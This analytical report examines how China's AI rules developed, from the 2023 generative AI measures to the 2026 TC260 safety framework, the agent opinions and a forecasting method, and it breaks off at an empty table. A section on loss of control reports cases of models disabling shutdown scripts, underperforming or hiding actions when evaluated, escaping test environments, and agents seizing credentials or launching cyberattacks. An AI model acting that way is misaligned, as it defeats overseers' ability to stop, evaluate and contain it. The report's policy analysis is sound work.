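The signs before a draft help predict what a rule will cover, but are much less useful for predicting how strict it will be. In January 2023, anyone who knew the 2019 content provisions could have guessed that a rule on chatbots would ban subversion, separatism and obscenity. Nothing in those provisions suggested that the CAC would demand true and accurate answers in April, then require only efforts to improve accuracy in July.

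A rule can also be strict in what its text demands, in how hard officials make it to get approval, or in how severely regulators punish violations. The text of the generative AI measures became milder in 2023, but getting a chatbot approved remained difficult.

### From the April draft to the July measures

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the CAC's draft of 11 April 2023 in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The table compares their translation with AGORA's English text of the final version of 10 July.

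| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so (Art. 7) |
| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service (Art. 4) |
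| Research | Covers "research, development, and use" (Art. 2) | Exempt if the provider does not offer the service to the public (Art. 2) |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service (Art. 6) | Services with public-opinion or mobilisation capacity (Art. 17) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to regulators; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
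| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Profiling users from their prompts | Banned (Art. 11) | No specific ban |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most. No developer can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true, so under the April wording the CAC could have found almost any chatbot in breach. Under the July wording, a company can defend itself by showing what it did to reduce errors.

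The research exemption may be a smaller change than the English translation suggests. The Chinese sentence in the draft can also mean that the rule covered development only when it led to a public service. On that reading, the July text clarified the rule's scope but did not narrow it.

Dropping the three-month deadline did not clearly help companies either. "Promptly" could mean much less than three months, and the final text added the duty to report. The dropped fine was trivial for a company the size of Baidu, and both versions let officials suspend a service and apply the much larger penalties in the data laws. The final text of the later AI companion measures added a small fine that was not in the draft.

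Users lost some protection between the draft and the final rules. The ban on profiling was dropped, and an almost complete ban on sharing users' prompts with others became a ban on sharing them illegally.

The July version did not shorten the list of political content in the same way. It dropped "economic order" but added the nation's image, national security and social stability. Outside that list, it added promises to support computing power, chips and public training data, and a commitment to "tolerant and cautious" supervision.

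### Who pressed for the changes

Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing specific amendments. According to Singer and Sheehan, the country's AI policy community had never pushed back so hard, and the final text reflected many of its suggestions. Large companies lobbied more quietly. Especially active was Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of Ernie Bot a month before the draft.

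The law firm Han Kun (2023) also published a commentary on the problems the draft would cause in practice and suggested fixes. The comment period closed on 10 May. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used public statements by companies and legal experts to infer what the comments probably contained.

This is good evidence that critics got much of what they asked for, but it can't show whose criticism led to the changes, because scholars, companies and the economic ministries wanted many of the same ones. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who later commented on the AI companion measures, called her analysis of the final text "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a title that party officials could easily accept.

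### Growth and control

Singer and Sheehan explain the softening as part of a cycle. When Chinese leaders think the country is behind in technology, they treat technology as a source of growth and regulate lightly. They tighten control when they feel strong, and are also more inclined to do so when the economy is healthy enough to absorb the cost.

The cycle starts with the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI. The science ministry led the work and the CAC had only a marginal role. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

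A crackdown on technology companies followed from 2020 to 2022. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, then fined Alibaba and opened the DiDi investigation. State bodies took board seats in some companies. The government also wiped out much of the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. Xi was campaigning for "common prosperity" at the time, and the party was preparing for its centenary in 2021. Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, so many in the party believed strict rules would not hold the industry back.

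The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and protests against Covid lockdowns broke out in November. By June 2023 youth unemployment was 21.3 per cent. The CAC published its softer measures a few weeks later, and this timing is the best evidence for the cycle.

The April draft is the hardest case for the cycle to explain. The CAC wrote it after ChatGPT's release and a year of very low growth, when the cycle would predict leniency. Singer and Sheehan say the regulators at first followed their established approach. That is plausible for an agency that changes more slowly than the leadership, but anyone who relied on the cycle to predict the draft's strictness would have been wrong.

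Their own growth figures raise another problem.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–19 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Light |
| 2021 | Strong | 8.4% | Strict |
| 2022 | Strong until ChatGPT in November | 3.1% | Strict |
| 2023 | Behind | 5.4% | Softer |
| 2025–26 | Strong | Weak in early 2025 | Mixed |

Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025. In the table, they appear to have diverged twice before then, with regulation following confidence both times. In 2022, when growth was 3.1 per cent, the CAC still fined DiDi and completed the deep synthesis provisions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because rules take a long time to write and those of 2022 may reflect decisions made when the economy was stronger. Growth is also only one measure of an economy, and in 2023 the property crisis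 and youth unemployment mattered at least as much.

Leaders' confidence is difficult to measure in advance. Market shares and research output give some idea, but an observer who infers that confidence from a crackdown cannot then use it to predict the crackdown.

### Law as a signal to industry

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Zhang, then at the University of Hong Kong, argues instead that China's recent AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal state support to the industry. She draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by giving people information and helping them coordinate. For example, a clause promising shared computing power can lead a city to build a data centre and an investor to back a start-up.

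Zhang expects leniency because the state has too many interests in AI to regulate it harshly. The state makes policy for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products. Job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy from AI do not yet threaten political stability, and American chip controls give officials another reason not to slow companies down.

The July 2023 text supports Zhang's view well. In it, the CAC removed user protections and added promises to developers. The softer consent clause in the AI companion measures fits the same pattern and is better evidence, because Zhang wrote before it existed.

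The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is harder for Zhang to explain, because the state was already an investor in AI and a major customer for it, yet it still cracked down on technology companies. She acknowledges the crackdown and says it deterred investment. She also cites the economic slump since early 2023 as a reason for leniency, so part of her argument depends on the same conditions as the cycle.

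Some of the enforcement she describes was harsh even while the text of the measures was becoming more lenient. By February 2023 the authorities had banned Tencent and Ant from offering ChatGPT through their platforms. Around the start of August, shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. These actions helped domestic companies if they mainly removed foreign competition, but they also kept unapproved chatbots from the public.

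### Control of information

The third explanation is that the party protects its control of public debate first and bargains over the rest. Zhang partly agrees, since she calls fear of losing that control the major driver of China's early AI regulation. Singer and Sheehan say the crackdown made content control the top priority. Both accounts therefore treat content control as a constraint on growth policy.

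The best evidence for judging strictness is how China's generative AI rules changed between the April 2023 draft and the July 2023 final version. The bans on political content stayed, while demands that would have cost companies more and protected the party less became weaker. The research exemption fits this pattern because a model that the public cannot use has little effect on public debate. The filing clause fits too, since its narrower version still covered services that can sway public opinion.

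But the party's desire to control information is constant, so it can't explain why other rules change. The party also cared about political content in 2017, when it regulated AI lightly. This priority also doesn't explain Alibaba's antitrust fine, the destruction of the tutoring industry or the ban on virtual partners for minors. It is most useful for identifying the clauses that the CAC will not give up. To predict the others, a forecaster needs to know who else is involved in making the rule.

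### The NDRC's growing role

The CAC issued the April 2023 draft alone. Seven bodies signed the final measures, with the NDRC listed second. Chinese officials read the order of signatories partly as a ranking of influence, with consequences for budgets and careers.

Singer and Sheehan describe how the NDRC tried to make other agencies consider economic growth through a procedure for evaluating the economic effects of new regulations, especially on business confidence. Such a procedure gives the NDRC grounds to object to a costly CAC draft without challenging the CAC's authority over content.

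The NDRC's role has since widened. It co-signed the AI companion measures, and the data agency under it drafted the November 2026 opinions on training data. On 17 July 2026, the NDRC published an action plan on international AI cooperation. According to the text printed by Yicai, the plan covers computing power and open-source models, but also common technical standards, sharing information on cyber threats, and safety governance.

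The NDRC's signature makes leniency more likely but does not guarantee it. The NDRC signed the AI companion measures, which became looser on training data but stricter on minors' virtual partners. There is no public record of what it asked for in either negotiation.

### A general AI law, delayed and revived

A general AI law would show more clearly which aims have priority, but work on one has stopped and started. A draft was in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan. Singer and Sheehan connect the delay to the same shift towards growth that softened the generative AI measures. According to the legal directory Chambers, earlier plans included a standalone law, but recent work has shifted towards promoting the industry's healthy development.

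The official wording became firmer during 2026. In March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported the same week that the justice minister, He Rong, had promised to accelerate such research.

The annual legislative plans followed on 11 May. The State Council's plan called for faster "comprehensive" legislation on AI and better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as summarised in MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan was more cautious, asking the departments concerned to research and draft AI legislation, with a debate to follow if circumstances allowed, as quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*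 (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that AI legislation was in the legislature's plans for both 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft was public.

The NDRC went further on 31 July, when its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said on 3 November that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main framework of an AI legal system.

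The November statement is good evidence that the planners want legislation soon, but it gave no date, and the NDRC cannot pass a law. At the legislature's usual pace, even a bill submitted in early 2027 would probably not pass before the second half of that year. "Basic, comprehensive legislation" could also mean several laws, although Jiang had spoken of a single law.

Wang's other remarks do not settle how strict such a law would be. Companies would have to manage risks more carefully and disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). They would also get transition periods, official guidance and "sandboxes" for particular industries, where they could test products with more room for mistakes. Government departments would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

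Scholars disagree more about how soon China needs an AI law than about the direction it should take. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that rules for particular uses should come first, with a single law later, once officials better understand the technology and its uses. Local governments are already experimenting with their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路*, a 2026 article in the state magazine *Liaowang*, described these laws as exploratory steps toward national safety rules.

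Zhi wants any national legislation to put innovation first, but he also proposes moving filing and security assessment from agency rules into higher-ranking law. That could make these requirements stricter without changing what companies have to do, because the existing data statutes allow much larger fines than the CAC's AI rules. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, came close to the continuity claim, telling the same newspaper that China's experience with social media, games and e-commerce had given it tools it could reuse for AI.

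### Strong models and a weak economy

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored official confidence while the economy was still weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan noticed early signs of tighter control. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

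These restrictions are strict, but they protect valuable technology and possible state secrets rather than users or public debate. Someone who followed only the CAC's published rules would have missed them.

Singer and Sheehan did not make a firm prediction about what would come next, because confidence pointed to control and the economy pointed to leniency. The government has since been strict in some areas and lenient in others. It introduced compulsory labels, raised fines in the Cybersecurity Law and banned virtual partners for minors. But it also weakened the consent rule for training on chats, the Supreme People's Court chose a lenient standard of liability, and the data agency proposed easier access to training data. Zhang's account would have predicted most of the lenient measures but not the ban on virtual partners. Control of information helps explain the labels but little else.

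The two CAC drafts on chatbots allow a more direct comparison. The CAC softened its generative AI draft in 2023, when Chinese models were behind, and much of its AI companion draft in 2026, when they were strong. According to research cited by ifeng, Chinese open models had by then reached 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads in a year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones. A lack of technological confidence therefore can't explain both changes.

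Economic weakness could explain both if it lasted into 2026. A simpler possible explanation is that the CAC publishes demanding drafts and then drops some of the requirements that companies and other ministries object to, whether the economy is strong or weak. The algorithm provisions offer a partial check from 2021, when confidence and growth were both high. Their final version dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags but added a clause on monopolies, so it was looser in one respect and stricter in another.

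Three rules are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a forecaster reading a new CAC draft should expect costly general duties to become weaker and political bans to stay, whatever the state of the economy. Protections for children may even become stricter.

### Text, approval and punishment

The CAC also kept its power to approve public chatbots despite the 2023 changes. The July text narrowed the duty to file, but public chatbots still have to file in practice. Zhang describes the result as a licensing requirement that no other country had when she wrote.

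Punishment depends even less on the text of AI rules. Regulators imposed the crackdown's harshest penalties under competition and data laws, including the Anti-Monopoly Law. The algorithm provisions, written in the same years, led platforms to add a switch to turn off recommendations, but many of their clauses were too vague to enforce.

Predicting each form of strictness also takes different evidence. Drafts and their co-signers are the best clues to the final text, while TC260's standards and companies' experience with local CAC offices are better guides to how strict approval will be. Severe punishment is the hardest to predict because it can depend on a company's conduct as well as the law, as it did in DiDi's case.

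## Risks that internet law did not cover: agents, weapons and loss of control

Forecasters can compare a new Chinese rule on chatbots with years of older internet rules on similar subjects. They have far fewer precedents for a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, or one that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. A website could carry instructions for making a weapon, but it could not adapt them to a reader's equipment or correct the reader's mistakes. If China's AI regulation departs from the pattern of its internet regulation, it will probably do so on risks like these.

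Chinese authorities have published a good deal about the risks from AI agents, weapons and loss of control, mostly as guidance. TC260 has issued three non-binding AI Safety Governance Frameworks since 2024. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies added policy opinions on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip.

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 released the frameworks on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each time during the national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work. For the latest version, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the CAC's technical centres, and various research institutes and companies, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on the CAC's WeChat account, 网信中国.

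TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, such as made-up answers or poisoned training data. Application risks come from accidents and misuse, including automated cyberattacks. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

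| Version | Main additions | Grading of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Flaws in the technology and harm from its use; brief references to weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control | None |
| 2.0 (2025) | Open models and job losses; a fuller treatment of weapons and loss of control | By level of intelligence, nature of use and scale |
| 3.0 (2026) | Separate entries for agents and robots; autonomous cyberattacks; self-improving AI | By the same three factors, with countermeasures to match the grade |

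Weapons and loss of control were not new concerns in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that version 1.0 of the framework already mentioned both, though the article compares that version to a declaration and the 2025 version to an instruction manual.

TC260 warned in version 2.0 that extremists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents while answering. Sheehan and Singer report that it proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. This is only a partial remedy, because a system that can search may find what its developer left out of training.

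The proposal still matters for the continuity claim. Chinese companies already filter training data, but mainly to control what a model says about politics and other banned subjects. Leaving weapons research out of the data would limit what the model can do. If the proposal became binding, it would come close to a limit on capabilities, which has no real counterpart in internet law.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem for regulators. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that a flaw in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could retrain such models for their own purposes. It proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. In version 3.0, it added that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticised closed models, because their makers set the safety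 rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them.

Filing, suspension and removal from app stores all require a company that runs a service. Once someone has copied an open model onto a private computer, the CAC has no service to suspend. Chinese companies are leading publishers of open models, so strict rules to address this would be expensive for an industry that the state supports.

### Models that do not stop when told

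The strongest passages in version 3.0 are about models' own behaviour. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps improve itself and then uses the gain to improve further. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology will advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it.

TC260 supports this with cases it attributes to industry reports, but it does not name the models. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to score better. A separate passage describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while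 pursuing a legitimate task.

By *anquan*, TC260 here clearly means dangers that a Western safety researcher would recognise. The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), must be read as carefully as *anquan*. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which explains the agent opinions, lists loss of control over behaviour alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. In that context the word could describe a phone assistant that deletes the wrong photographs, so a forecaster who reads every use of *shikong* as fear for human survival will overestimate that fear.

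Much of version 3.0 is about such ordinary failures. TC260 lists four groups of risk for agents:

- An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand its goal, or an outsider may redirect it.
- The tools and plug-ins it calls may be faulty or malicious.
- Its long-term memory may leak, or may hold false information that an attacker planted.

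The longest of the three appendices is a risk-management framework for agents. The entry on robots covers injuries, failures that spread through a group of machines, and emotional dependence, which regulators had already raised as a concern about companion apps.

TC260 also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain, in the same class as poisoned data, though this risk has more to do with trade policy.

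### Grades, tests and off switches

TC260's grading system is easier to turn into rules than its warnings are. Under the system, a model that helps run a city's electricity supply would rank higher for its use, and probably for its scale, than one that writes poems for a few thousand people, and it would need stronger safeguards.

Chinese regulators have graded computer systems since 1994 and data since 2021. The level of intelligence is a newer factor in grading, and it means a model could receive a higher grade for being more capable even if its use had not changed. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

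The countermeasures combine management rules with technical controls. For loss of control, version 2.0 proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also had more than thirty measures for different stages of a product's life, such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version. Version 3.0 has a section on regulatory sandboxes.

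In state broadcaster CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in the same piece that routine professional testing for contaminated data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails was still lacking. Regulators would have to wait until someone could run such tests reliably before requiring companies to pass them.

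The frameworks can influence companies without being law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick. Guidance has also led to standards before. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and the standard on labelling AI-made content took effect the following September. But labelling already had the CAC's backing and a basis in the deep synthesis provisions, so its quick arrival is weak evidence that a standard on loss of control will come as quickly.

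### The May 2026 opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued implementation opinions on AI agents. The English text in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

Clause 6 separates three kinds of decision:

1. Some decisions belong to the user alone.
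2. An agent may make others once the user has authorised it.
3. An agent may make the rest by itself.

Users must have the right to know what an agent is doing on its own, and they must have the final say over it. The agent must stay within the authority the user has given it.

The opinions call for boundaries between these tiers but do not define them. Suppose a woman asks her phone to arrange a trip to Chengdu. It seems safe to let the agent search for trains on its own, but it would need her permission to read her calendar. Paying for the ticket could fall into any of the tiers, depending on the amount and what she agreed to earlier. The detailed rules will also have to cover timing, because a final say is of little use to her if she learns of a payment or a deleted file too late to reverse it.

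Under the opinions, the CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, and to use filing, testing and product recalls there. The opinions also support compulsory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A bank's lending agent would probably face far more checks than an agent that sorts office email, though clause 11 does not name finance.

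Other clauses are closer to older internet policy. Officials are to explore a platform for registering agents, with digital identities and information about their developers. They are also to prevent agents from encouraging addiction among minors and the elderly. The text published in Chinese and English by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, includes an instruction to introduce agents step by step, starting with easier uses.

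Because the document on AI agents is a set of policy opinions, it is not enforceable against companies in the way a departmental rule is. Its safety clauses mostly direct officials to research, explore and improve things, and they set no fines. The government's English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "guidelines" and highlights 19 uses the document promotes. The CAC presented it as a way of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan. Regulators would still need to use powers in an existing law or write another rule to make a recall or a new type of filing compulsory.

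The opinions are separate from the AI companion measures, which are binding and took effect on 15 July. The two are easy to confuse because the same three agencies signed both, and Chinese companies had called their companion characters "agents". The July measures apply to companion apps, including those that can also do tasks such as booking a train, but not to booking agents that offer no sustained emotional interaction.

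### From opinions to phones

Six months later the industry ministry issued a notice turning part of this policy into more specific requirements. The notice brings agents preinstalled on phones, tablets and wearable devices under the existing rules for connecting equipment to telecoms networks (People's Daily Online, *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了*, 2026).

The notice has three main requirements. Each agent should have a unique identity code based on a new series of national standards. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade an agent on devices already in use must submit a plan to the ministry, then a report, and pass an expert review before formally offering the upgraded service. An agent may not access another company's app unless the app's developer has agreed by electronic signature.

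A notice ranks below the CAC's departmental rules, but phone makers will find the ministry's notice hard to ignore because the ministry supervises their hardware and they need network approval to sell it. Its involvement supports Sheehan's 2023 expectation that the ministry would matter more as AI regulation moved beyond online content.

The identity code extends the old principle that everything online should have a responsible party. The review of upgrades resembles the CAC's requirement to reassess a chatbot after an important change, though here the ministry's experts check the result before release. The app-consent rule, which is less familiar, protects one company's software from another's agent, but could also help large platforms keep rival agents out.

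The ministry had practical reasons to act. On 6 November the China Academy of Industrial Internet warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user. Such an agent may delete data or send commands with no record of approval. This is a loss of control, but an identity code and a good log can help investigators trace it.

Softer measures accompany the notice. Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on trust and connections between agents at the Wuzhen internet conference, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Beijing's city government plans to explore graded supervision of agents. Phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao had completed filing in Beijing by October, so regulators could apply the chatbot procedure to some agents without waiting for a special rule.

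### Old tools and the gaps between them

Most of the proposed tools have a clear ancestor, but not all of them do.

| Tool | Closest older counterpart | Legal force for the new risks |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and testing | Website filing; algorithm and model filing | Binding for public AI services; only proposed as a special duty for agents in sensitive sectors |
| Identity codes | Real-name registration | Ministry notice, for preinstalled agents |
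| Review of upgrades | Reassessment after major changes | Ministry notice, for preinstalled agents |
| Grading by risk | Grades for computer systems and data | Guidance |
| Emergency response | Incident reporting since 1994 | General duties on cybersecurity incidents; guidance on loss of control |
| Tiers of decision authority | User consent, but only loosely | Policy opinions |
| Recall of an agent | Recalls of physical goods | Policy opinions |
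| Keeping weapons data out of training | Filtering of banned content | Guidance |

The older tools work best when a known company offers a service to the public, such as a phone assistant. They work badly when the danger arises inside a laboratory, because the generative AI measures exempt models that the public cannot use. Yet some of the worst behaviour in version 3.0 happened during testing, before any ordinary user was involved. A company that used a powerful model only to improve its next model could stay outside the filing system until it launched a product.

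The tests for chatbots also cover five groups of risks, but none of these includes a model's ability to design a weapon, copy itself or deceive its evaluators. A model could therefore pass every threshold and still be dangerous in those ways.

Existing law covers some of the consequences. Breaking into a computer network is illegal, and network operators must respond to and report incidents. A chatbot that gave a user a recipe for a chemical weapon would probably also breach the catch-all ban on content that other laws prohibit. But these rules apply to the answer or the attack, when the model already has the ability to produce it. None of the binding AI rules in force by early December 2026 specifically requires a developer to test a model for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, or to stop training if it finds them.

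The continuity claim describes the binding rules well, since even the phone notice mostly adapts registration, review and consent. It describes official thinking less well, because TC260 has proposed off switches and limits on weapons knowledge that few people would have predicted from the rules on websites.

### The party journal, the summits and the slowdown

Official language became stronger in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of slipping out of human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as systems improve themselves, could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential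 risk in such an authoritative outlet.

A party journal carries more political weight than a standards committee, but its essays are not instructions to regulators. In its campaign against Toutiao, the *People's Daily* identified a particular kind of product and called for better regulation of it. A warning about human survival gives a ministry much less guidance on what rules to write.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). TC260 had used nearly the same phrase in its framework two months earlier, so the wording was not just for foreign audiences.

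The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). After a summit in September, the United States announced a more practical step, a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis, but it places no duty on Chinese developers.

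In the United States, some people building AI asked for more control over its pace. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling for an international effort to control the speed of automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown.

Such proposals conflict with a common view in China. In May, Geopolitechs summed up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reported that many Chinese experts think American scenarios about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down.

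That answer is reasonable for an agent that stays within its limits, but less convincing for the cases TC260 described four months later, in which models took permissions without authorisation, left their test environments and disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. The disagreement is largely about whether such limits will hold for more capable systems, and the experts' argument, as Geopolitechs describes it, does not show that they will.

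Local policy in October still favoured speed. In Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), Lin Jianhua, a deputy head of Beijing's development and reform commission, said the city wanted to support models that learn while in use and evolve by themselves, and to keep raising the upper limit of models' intelligence. Lin also promised shared facilities for security testing. But a month earlier TC260, the national standards committee, had called for vigilance over this kind of self-improving AI, describing it as a possible threat to human control.

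### Serious concern or mostly talk?

There is good evidence that the concern is more than diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations meetings at which China presented a different AI initiative. The people who wrote version 2.0 also help write the standards that Chinese companies have to deal with. Hong Yanqing, the TC260 member who proposed the test for emotional interaction, considered the inclusion of extreme risks one of its most important changes.

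The concern has also become specific enough for engineers to test. Version 1.0 mentioned AI with self-awareness beyond human control, while Version 3.0 describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Xi told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and TC260 repeats those three items in its principle on preventing loss of control. Outside government, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University, covers risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its listed contributors include an expert from a national electronics standards institute.

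There are reasons to doubt how much weight the authorities give these warnings. In the same framework that warns of loss of control, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it proposes research into principles that countries could agree on. The frameworks also serve diplomacy, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China, includes TC260's stated aim of building consensus among governments and international organisations. Geopolitechs notes that catastrophic risk is not at the centre of the agent opinions, which give far more attention to industrial uses.

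Officials were willing to act firmly on agents when they saw another kind of security at stake. Just over two weeks before the opinions came out, the foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The decision protected a valuable company from foreign ownership but did not make its agents safer.

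The two cases concern different people and different stages of policy, so they conflict less than they seem to. The experts around TC260 seem to take loss of control seriously, and the *Qiushi* essay shows that the subject has reached the party's most authoritative publications. The agencies that can impose costs on industry have so far acted on the risks that resemble familiar problems, such as permissions, identity and unauthorised access. Requiring companies to test models for weapons knowledge would be a modest next step, since they already test chatbots before launch. Requiring them to test models they use only internally would be a much bigger change, because it would cover development that the CAC chose to exempt in 2023.

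## Making a forecast and checking it against past rules

A usable forecast specifies what an agency will do, by when and with what probability. A forecast that China will take a "modest next step" on dangerous AI is too vague to score later. Past internet and AI rules suggest a procedure for making specific forecasts, and we can also use them to test that procedure roughly.

### Six steps

1. Name the product and the harm. "AI agents" is too broad, while "a phone assistant that exposes bank balances" is specific enough. A product with several harms needs several forecasts.
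2. Match the harm to a risk that Chinese laws or official documents already describe. If nothing matches, expect guidance long before a binding rule.
3. Find the tool that regulators already use for that risk. For political content it is usually a list of bans plus filing, for data it is consent, and for addiction it is identity checks and time limits. Economic harm has no standard tool, so look at the general statutes.
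4. Look for drafting signs, such as a stopgap rule or a company summons, and give little weight to unconfirmed reports.
5. Adjust for growth and control. Costly general duties tend to weaken before the final text, while political bans stay.
6. Forecast the text and its enforcement separately, with a date and a probability for each. Companies can also make a rule stricter than its text. ByteDance and Alibaba did so by disabling custom characters, a step that Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported in advance.

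Past cases can supply a starting probability for the later stages, such as the chance that the CAC will finish a new set of rules within a year of publishing the draft. It finished its rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and AI companions within ten months, but took more than a year over facial recognition, so four of the five were done within a year. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure, which gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 71 per cent. A forecaster could then adjust that figure for the particular draft.

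No such figure exists for the period before a draft, because nobody has counted the concerns that never led to a draft. Probabilities at that stage are based mostly on judgement.

### What a forecaster could have predicted at the end of 2022

At the end of 2022, ChatGPT had been public for a month. The algorithm provisions were in force, the CAC had signed the deep synthesis provisions, and minors were limited to three hours of online games in a normal week. The table shows the forecast that the procedure gives from that record alone and compares it with events up to early December 2026.

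| Subject | Forecast from the 2022 record | What happened | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
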